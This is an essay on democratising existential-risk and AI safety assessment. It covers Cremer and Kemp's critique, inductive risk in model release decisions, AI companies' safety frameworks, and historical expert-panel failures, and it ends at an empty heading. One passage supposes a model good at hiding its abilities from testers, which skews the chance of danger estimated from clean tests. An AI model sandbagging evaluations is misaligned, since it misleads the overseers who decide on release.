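Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published their criticism of existential risk research while working at two of the field's leading centres, in Oxford and Cambridge. They say the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value the chance for people to become, or be replaced by, longer-lived and happier beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, whoever has it. Strong longtermists hold that, in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-run future.

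Together these beliefs can make the future outweigh the present. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Someone who accepts this calculation could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk.

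The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential for desirable development, including a failure to reach "technological maturity". By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. Readers who would be content with a low-technology future would need an estimate based on a different definition.

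Cremer and Kemp think few people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. This evidence is indirect, since neither survey measured what existential-risk researchers or the general public thought about the future. But most people probably don't regard a pause in technological progress as comparable to everyone's death.

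Unusual values matter more when their holders influence policy. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord's recommendations on AI favoured research into making advanced systems safe and left out delaying or stopping their development. For someone who sees technological stagnation as a catastrophe, stopping is dangerous too. They also object to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation, in which everyone might wear a device with cameras and microphones. Governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency, so such surveillance could itself cause a disaster.

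Cremer and Kemp make three arguments for democracy. The future of humanity is a shared project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling reason. Diverse groups should also reason better. And voters can act as a fail-safe, since they are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices a billion living people for a slightly better chance of an intergalactic utopia. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider pool of citizens to approve those policies. They would also recruit researchers with more varied beliefs and backgrounds, and separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical question of which futures are worth having.

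### The replies

In *Democratising Risk – or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post from December 2021, Cremer wrote that many readers in the effective altruism movement had improved the paper before publication with careful criticism. Others said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant, and that the community was already diverse. According to Cremer, some of these people then tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. This is one side's account of a private dispute, but two researchers inside the field were well placed to notice such pressure.

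The complaint that the approach does not exist is somewhat persuasive. Cremer and Kemp call it an "ideal type", a simplified picture that no individual has to match. As evidence of its influence, they report that Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations in 2021, while an alternative framework had 24. But people also cite papers they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp do when they cite Bostrom. A survey of what existential-risk researchers value would have been stronger evidence.

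People can also be concerned about AI catastrophe without holding any of the three beliefs. A 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within thirty years amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people already alive or soon to be born. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. So their criticism applies mainly to wider definitions of existential risk and to extreme remedies, and much less to an estimate of how likely an AI system is to help someone cause a pandemic. Their complaint that the field rarely considers stopping dangerous technology is also less accurate now that people in the same movement are campaigning for a treaty to slow AI development.

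Their claim about group reasoning relies heavily on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose model shows conditions under which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. In that model, everyone can recognise a better solution when someone finds it, which people arguing about extinction risk from AI cannot do. After eight weeks of debate in 2023, sceptics and worried participants were still far apart.

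A longtermist can reply that if future people count, everyone alive today is a small and unrepresentative group too, and voters may neglect those who cannot vote. But this gives philosophers no particular authority, because they know no more than anyone else about what future people will want.

Public control might also be a weaker fail-safe than Cremer and Kemp hope. They note that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that critics find the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Caution about one risk can increase another, as when a country closes its reactors and burns more coal. Public control would change which risks a society takes but might not reduce the total risk.

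Existential-risk researchers have also argued about whether democracy and deference to experts are compatible. If most voters rejected climate science and wanted to repeal every climate policy, someone fully committed to democracy would have to let them, while a defender of peer-reviewed science would want to stop them. Under Collins and Evans's division between technical and political phases, which assumes that the two can be separated, experts would estimate how much warming a policy would cause and voters would decide whether to accept it.

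### The habits of the AI safety community

Cremer and Kemp wrote about existential-risk research in general, but AI safety grew out of the same circles. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on its direction. By December 2021, the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned extinction.

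In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation in the movement, win a prize judged by its members and then receive a grant from its main funder. At each step, people who find the basic argument convincing are more likely to continue.

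Physicists also learn their subject from people who agree about it, but experiments regularly force them to change their minds, and no experiment can do that for an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. If a hundred safety researchers learned about the risk from the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the conclusion separately. A panel that wants independent opinions should ask candidates what their views are and how they formed them.

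*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act compatibly with human values. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, so the measure may make the field look worse than it is. Checking how many of these papers other teams had replicated a few years later would be more informative. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations substantively. These researchers apparently admit uncertainty readily, but outsiders rarely test their claims before publication.

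### How the cost of an error sets the evidence required

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad a mistake would be, which is known as the problem of inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on the consequences of being wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

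An AI company deciding whether to release a model faces two possible errors. It might release a dangerous model, or it might hold back a safe one. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs L billion dollars. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has the lower expected cost when

p × L < (1 − p) × 1, or p < 1 / (1 + L).

Suppose also that assessors initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. The tests are independent, and each one exposes a dangerous model half the time and never raises a false alarm. The initial odds of danger are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and every clean result halves them.

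| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 10% | 2 |
| $99 billion | 1% | 5 |
| $999 billion | 0.1% | 8 |

Two clean tests of a model are enough when a failure would be minor and easy to reverse, but the same two tests are far too few when it would be severe and lasting. Navaie applies this principle to alignment research, arguing that a safety claim should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

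The example also shows why it matters who decides. A company that could lose at most $9 billion before going bankrupt would stop after two tests, when the chance of danger would be about 5.9%. If the real damage would be $999 billion, the company would be imposing an expected loss of about $59 billion, nearly all of it on other people, to avoid a delay costing $1 billion. Even a company that read the evidence correctly and had ordinary values would do this if it counted only its own losses.

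### Big bang, low bar

The same reasoning can favour the specialists who warn about AI. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to found the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, calls the principle "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price therefore thinks critics of AI warnings are wrong to dismiss them because catastrophe is unproven or improbable, as they often do, unless the probability is very low.

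A minister might give the alarmed researchers only a 2% chance of being right about a model. If a mistake would cost $999 billion, 2% is still twenty times the highest acceptable risk. The minister can therefore order more tests without trusting these researchers more than their critics or sharing their values. So the unusual make-up of the AI safety community is a reason to doubt its estimates, but a weak reason to do nothing.

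Scenarios should still have to meet some threshold of plausibility. Cremer and Kemp suggest one so that speculation doesn't absorb all the attention and money. They describe the problem of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. One way to apply the threshold would be to check whether each step of a scenario is consistent with what people already know. A warning that a model could help someone make a known pathogen passes easily, because people have made pathogens and testers can measure how much the model helps.

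Price's principle applies to the remedies too. If worldwide surveillance had even a small chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, governments should take a warning about that as seriously as the warning about AI. Historians and political scientists are probably best able to give such a warning, so the principle also supports wider membership.

### Can estimates be free of values?

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a simpler division of labour, in which scientists report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might go to children or to animals. The evidence that the batch is safe is the same in both cases, but the two uses require different standards, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis would suit both. In the AI example, the chance of danger after two clean tests is 5.9%, however great the damage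 would be. Testers can report that figure, and the people at risk can decide whether it is low enough.

Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5.9% also accepts a claim, that 5.9% is the right figure, and must decide that the evidence for it is good enough. This is true, but few users would worry if that decision changed the figure only slightly.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas used research on whether dioxins cause cancer to show that such choices can matter a great deal. Pathologists had looked at the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks a false alarm, and calling it healthy risks missing a real danger. By the time a regulator receives a probability, other people have made many choices of this kind.

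AI assessments involve similar choices. In the example above, the testers assumed that each test would expose a dangerous model half the time. If the real figure were 10%, because the model was good at hiding its abilities, the chance that it was dangerous after passing eight tests would be 9.7% instead of 0.1%. There may be no good evidence about which assumption is right. A tester then has a reason to use 10% if they mainly fear missing a danger, or 50% if they mainly fear needless delay.

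Defenders of value-free science have a good answer, which the philosopher Gregor Betz set out in 2013. Scientists can hedge instead of choosing between the assumptions. The testers can say that the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 9.7%, and explain what the difference depends on. That statement is much less likely to be wrong than either number alone, and it leaves the choice to someone with the authority to make it. But a minister may find so wide a range useless and ask for a single figure.

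Douglas's later work sensibly limits the role of values in cases where scientists cannot hedge everything. Values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not replace evidence. For example, a tester who fears a catastrophe can reasonably run more tests, but must not record a clean result as a failure.

Estimating a risk can therefore be usefully, though not completely, separated from deciding whether to accept it. The separation works well when assessors publish their ranges and assumptions, and fails when they report only a word such as "low". Cremer and Kemp similarly want to separate risk analysis from ethics where possible, while admitting that the analysis will always be partly subjective. Even a perfect estimate would not settle who may accept the risk for everyone else, a question the physicist Adrian Kent raised about particle colliders.

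### Whom developers and governments ask

Judging by their published policies, AI companies hardly consult the public about acceptable risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the practice, 10% for a minimal reference, 25% for partial treatment, and 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough treatment. Vague language such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

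One criterion was whether the company seeks outside guidance, including public input, when it sets its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it uses relevant research and information from industry forums, not for consulting the public. Almost all the other companies scored 0%.

The companies have also not told the public what chance of severe harm they would accept, so citizens cannot say whether it is too high. A complete risk tolerance would combine a level of harm with a probability, such as less than a 1% chance of $500 million in damage per year, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had published one. OpenAI, for example, had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not said what probability of such harm it would accept.

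These scores cover only published frameworks, so a company that consulted people privately would get no credit. The evaluators used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall, and this could have biased the scores. But private consultation would do little for public consent, and the companies' scores on this criterion hardly differed, which leaves little for bias to explain.

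Governments do more, although the evidence about them is less direct. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. One of its 22 indicators combines public participation with media oversight, risk communication and AI education. Researchers answered yes or no to five questions about each country:

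- Has it held a public consultation on AI policy or legislation since 2024?
- Has it published a summary of the comments or explained how it handled them?
- Does it offer the public official advice on AI risks?
- Does it have a national AI literacy or training programme?
- Can people report AI-related problems through an official channel?

They then placed the country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | Requirement |
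|---|---|
| S | Yes to all five |
| A | Consultation, plus either a published response or a complaints channel |
| B | Consultation, plus risk advice, education or a complaints channel |
| C | At least one of consultation, risk advice and education |
| D | None of these three |

Nearly 40% of the countries, or about nine of the 24, reached tier S or A. Tiers S, A and B all require a consultation, so the share of countries that consulted the public is at least that high. But a country can reach tier A by holding a consultation and running a complaints channel, without explaining what it did with people's comments. Researchers recorded a "no" where they found no public evidence, which may understate what less transparent governments do.

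The indicator also covers consultation on any AI policy, so a government could qualify by asking about copyright or the labelling of AI-generated images without mentioning catastrophe. The World Internet Conference lists the indicators most relevant to each type of risk, and it includes public participation under misinformation and social harms but not under catastrophic and existential risks. The indicators it lists there are safety research, testing, deployment controls, independent verification and information-sharing between countries. The list is only a selection, but it matches the companies' approach of treating catastrophe as a matter for specialists.

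The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) scores governments from 0 to 1 on whether they involve civil society organisations. The score depends on whether a government consulted these groups while drafting policy, whether the policy provides for continuing participation or oversight, and whether working arrangements exist. Policy provisions still in draft earn half credit. This method rewards lasting involvement better than counting consultations does, but campaign groups and charities are not a cross-section of the public. An earlier study of national AI strategies in 68 countries and the European Union, summarised by The Living Library, examined whether officials had consulted citizens and responded to their comments. It concluded that policy-makers were missing an opportunity to build trust.

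## Whether narrow panels failed because they were narrow

Critics who want a wider range of people to assess catastrophic risk often point to expert panels that misjudged a danger. If those panels failed because their members all came from one field or circle, adding other people should help. But a panel can also fail because its members have a stake in the answer, because managers overrule the people who understand the danger, or because nobody asks how much risk is acceptable. Adding members does little to fix some of these problems.

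### The particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some readers of *Scientific American* feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he said it might create a "strangelet". This hypothetical speck of matter, with certain unlikely properties, could convert everything it touched into more of the same and eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger, as Johnson (2016), a law professor, recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

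In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained that a disaster would require four things at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to matter, a collision would have to produce one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. The panel thought each of these unlikely. It also cited evidence from the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The panel concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

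Critics of the RHIC review object to the panel's reasoning. The Earth's survival since the collider started in 2000 is weak evidence of the review's quality, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the machine had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it.

The physicist Adrian Kent made the most detailed complaint in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He left aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether the evidence from space was reassuring enough by itself. That evidence gives only an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. Under cautious assumptions, the first version of the Brookhaven review implied a limit of about 1 in 10,000, which its authors said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent tested such limits by multiplying them by the world's population, then about six billion.

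| Source of the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, revised version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Three physicists linked to CERN | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. He took a stricter standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which aim to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by six billion people gives a limit on the risk of human extinction of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would make the limit about ten million times stricter.

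These limits are open to dispute because they ignore the benefits of the research, a criticism Kent accepts as partly fair. His better point is that nobody had agreed on a limit beforehand. People at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of a devastating impact. Kent found that some thoughtful people considered this reasonable and others irrational, a disagreement that physics cannot settle. After he complained, the Brookhaven panel removed the word "comfortable" and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised review.

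The physicists linked to CERN made a plainer mistake. They calculated that the annual risk of RHIC destroying the Earth was at most 1 in 500 million, and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the annual risk were 1 in 500 million, the chance of destroying the Earth during those years would be about 63%.

Most of the people who found these faults were physicists who had no part in the experiment. Johnson had no training in physics, but he caught an error in Kent's own paper. He tried to derive Kent's published limit of 1 in 5,000 from the Brookhaven figures and could not. Kent checked the limit and corrected it to 1 in 10,000.

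### How close the assessors were

The judge Richard Posner observed that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for their own theories. One member called the safety question absurd. But the panel included Robert Jaffe, who had helped to develop the theory of strange matter in 1984, and Jack Sandweiss, who had led an experiment that looked for strangelets and found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). A panel without such people would have been more independent but would have known much less about strangelets.

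CERN had the same difficulty with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which critics feared might produce a black hole. Four of the five members of its 2008 safety group came from CERN's own theory division. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) puts all five there, but the title page of *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) lists one at an institute in Moscow. One of the four CERN members had also co-written the main study the group relied on, and his co-author was expecting a visiting post at CERN. John Ellis, a member of the group, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

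Johnson is also suspicious because the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's next review, in 2003, relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which a prominent physicist questioned a year later. By 2008 CERN had added evidence from dense stars that cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. People determined to reach one answer could have changed the argument this way, but so would honest researchers who took each objection seriously, and the later case was stronger than the earlier ones.

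### When the calculation may be wrong

A very small probability is only as reliable as the argument that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

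In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A better calculation that lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

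A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would deserve retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One of the collider analyses needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 3 in 1,000 chance of at least one mistake.

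In August 1999, NASA's Cassini spacecraft, carrying 33 kilograms of plutonium, flew close to the Earth to gain speed. Johnson reports that NASA had put the chance of a navigational design error sending it off course at 7 in 10 billion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later, NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used imperial instead of metric units. Anyone who had seen that happen would have put the chance of such a mistake higher than 7 in 10 billion.

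The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning about colliders. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such planets usually survive. They filled the gap and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not made the conclusion wrong. Jaffe and colleagues similarly say that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the evidence from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion whether or not the report was sound, a flaw would add nothing to the risk.

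Ord and colleagues know that the chance of disaster if the LHC's safety case is flawed is hard to estimate, so they ask how low it would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, out of a population of 6.5 billion, and the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Many physicists would put it far lower, since nobody has observed any sign of the phenomena a disaster would require. They may well be right, but that judgement is separate from the safety case, and Ord and colleagues wanted someone to defend it openly, which they thought would take an interdisciplinary group.

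Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only once in a million cases, and the total risk in the first example falls to about two in a billion. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total is about one in ten million, fifty times higher. People who trained together are more likely to share such an assumption, so a reviewer from another field can be more useful than a third colleague from the same one.

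For AI, this correction matters mainly when someone says a risk is tiny. It would barely change a forecaster's estimate of 10%. But suppose a company estimates in its safety case that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total is about 0.11%, eleven times the company's figure.

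### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the British hills in May 1986. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and Scotland soon followed. The restrictions covered more than four million sheep, roughly a fifth of the national flock, on about 9,000 farms, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. On 24 July the ban became indefinite.

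Government scientists had expected the soil to bind the caesium, as lowland clay does, but the hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium keeps passing into the grass and then into the sheep. *Radiocaesium*, a page by the Macaulay Institute, a Scottish soil-research centre, confirms that the early predictions were wrong for these soils. In 1999 a minister told Parliament that he still could not say when the contamination would end (Hansard, 1999). The ban was supposed to last three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012, 26 years after it began.

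This is only partly a story of farmers who knew better than scientists, though people often tell it that way. Knowing how caesium behaves in peat requires soil chemistry, and scientists who studied upland soils were best placed to predict how long the ban would last. The farmers knew other things, including how hill sheep respond to being fenced in. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the study that made the case famous, describes a trial in which scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground and fenced sheep into small plots to measure whether it reduced contamination. Farmers warned that the sheep would lose condition in the plots, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the trial.

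Wynne wrote mainly about trust, and he argues that whether people accept scientific advice depends largely on their relationship with the institution that gives it. Many of these farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and they suspected that some of the caesium came from there. When the officials' confident estimate of three weeks turned out to be wrong, the farmers had another reason to doubt them.

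Outsiders could also make the scientists' mistake of 1986, which was to apply a result from the wrong kind of soil. In 1988 the Country Landowners' Association said that only erosion would remove caesium from the soil. The government replied, in a written answer in Hansard (1988), that the claim rested on an American study of silty river soil and did not apply to peaty hills.

A wider panel would probably have helped here if it had included the right people. An upland soil scientist might have prevented the bad forecast, and two or three hill farmers could have improved the trial. A random sample of citizens would probably not have had either kind of knowledge.

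### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later the government asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger. The other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a vet. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. But in March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new human disease, variant CJD, which has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

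In 2000, an inquiry set up by the government and led by the judge Lord Phillips traced the reassuring conclusion to an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. The working party thought BSE probably came from scrapie and would behave like it, and people had lived alongside scrapie for more than two hundred years without apparent harm.

The Southwood group's four members came from four different fields, so by the usual measure it was not very narrow. But it had no specialist in spongiform encephalopathies, although Britain had a leading research unit on them in Edinburgh. The members consulted people who knew the subject, but none of those people shared responsibility for the conclusion. This case therefore supports adding a more specialised expert rather than a member of the public.

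Such an expert might not have changed the outcome, because the comparison with scrapie also appealed to many specialists. But someone who had spent years infecting laboratory animals with these diseases would have known that an agent can behave differently after passing through a new species, and could have pressed the others on how far to rely on a comparison with sheep.

The panel also had nobody from the trades that would have to carry out the precautions. In 1988 the government banned cattle feed made from cattle and sheep, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest offal from human food. The Phillips Inquiry found that mills kept contaminating cattle feed with traces of feed meant for pigs and poultry, and that an amount the size of a peppercorn could infect a cow. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as clean. Mill foremen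 and slaughterhouse workers could probably have predicted these problems.

Wider membership would have done less to change how the government used the report. For years, officials and ministers cited it as if it had established that beef was safe, and they rarely repeated its warning. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, so it had a reason to prefer the report's reassuring findings.

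### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had foreseen the danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) draws on interviews that two of them gave to National Public Radio. Six months before the disaster, Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing of a possible catastrophe and loss of life. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly.

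Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. On a conference call, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers and told NASA to go ahead.

NASA's managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle. Management told the official investigation that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, asked the engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 0.025% at the managers' figure and about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵) at the engineers' figure. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights,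 or roughly 1 in 68, which was slightly worse than the engineers had estimated.

No new member could have told NASA more about the seals than the engineers who had worked on them. Those engineers needed the power to stop the launch. It is also unclear whether giving the astronauts a say would have helped. They had the largest stake of anyone, but people at risk can have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. Johnson quotes the astronaut Mike Mullane, who wrote that he and his colleagues were "terrified of saying anything" that might cost them their place on a flight.

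### Which faults would wider membership cure?

| Cause of failure | Clearest example | Would wider membership help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No specialist in spongiform encephalopathies on the Southwood group; poor knowledge of upland soil and sheep in Cumbria | Yes, if the new members have the missing knowledge |
| Conflict of interest | Collider physicists reviewing experiments they wanted | Only if the new members are independent and free to disagree in public |
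| Pressure from above | Managers overruling the Challenger engineers | Very little |
| Unexamined values | The "comfortable" margin in the first Brookhaven review | Yes, though agreeing on a limit beforehand could also work |

The best argument for a wider panel is that a narrow one may lack knowledge it needs, but such gaps are much easier to see after the event. In 1986 nobody at the Ministry of Agriculture thought that the length of the ban depended on peat. A panel is more likely to find these gaps in time if it asks people who work at each step between the hazard and the harm, from the feed mill to the slaughterhouse.

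Conflicts of interest are harder to fix by adding people, because a field's experts may all depend on the same institution. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Ord and colleagues recommend a method that the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested for colliders. One team tries to assess the risk objectively, a "red team" tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. This gives some experts a reason to look for flaws, even if both teams come from the same field. AI panels also have conflicts of interest, and these involve larger sums of money.

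Nuclear physics has an unusually frank example of unexamined values. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. He decided not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, because he thought a lawyer should not judge a matter of nuclear physics. Compton later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong." Physicists were the right people to judge whether the reactor would run out of control, but Hutchins had as much right as Compton to a view on how much danger to impose on Chicago in order to win a war.

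The reactor worked safely, and the project might have lost valuable time if someone had asked Hutchins. When other people have a say over which risks are acceptable, they will sometimes refuse one that would have turned out well. The argument from inductive risk is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will choose better.

### What a list of failures cannot show

All four cases are famous because critics found something wrong with them, so they cannot show how often narrow panels fail. Research on local knowledge has the same weakness. According to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, it consists mainly of case studies, and in one after another local people turn out to have understood their surroundings better than the experts did. Researchers have less reason to write about local people who disagreed with the experts and were wrong.

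A collection of failures can mislead when one kind of panel is much more common than the other. Suppose governments appoint 1,000 narrow panels and 50 wide ones, and that 2% of the narrow panels and 4% of the wide ones make a serious mistake. The wide panels fail twice as often, but a historian who collected the mistakes would find 20 by narrow panels and only two by wide ones, and might conclude that wide panels were safer.

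Narrow groups have also been right. Before the first atomic bomb test, a few physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They worked in secret and consulted no outsiders, and Kent judges that they "fairly definitively refuted the possibility". In 1954, designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Both groups were narrow, so narrowness alone cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

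A fair comparison would start from a complete list of panels, such as every group that a government asked to assess a new hazard between 1980 and 2010. Researchers would record each panel's membership, independence and conclusions before looking up what happened. They would count false alarms as well as missed dangers, because a panel could avoid missing any danger by calling everything dangerous. They would also compare panels that faced similar questions, since governments may appoint wider panels for the most difficult and disputed questions.

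An experiment would give clearer evidence. Several AI companies could each ask a panel of technical specialists and a mixed panel to assess a new model, giving both the same information, time and access to staff. Each panel would list ways the model might cause harm and estimate how likely each was within a year. Researchers could then compare how many of the actual incidents each panel had foreseen, and how many of the harms it listed did not occur. Because catastrophes are rare, the researchers would have to test the panels on smaller failures, and a panel that predicts those well might still miss a catastrophe.

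## What participatory technology assessment has achieved

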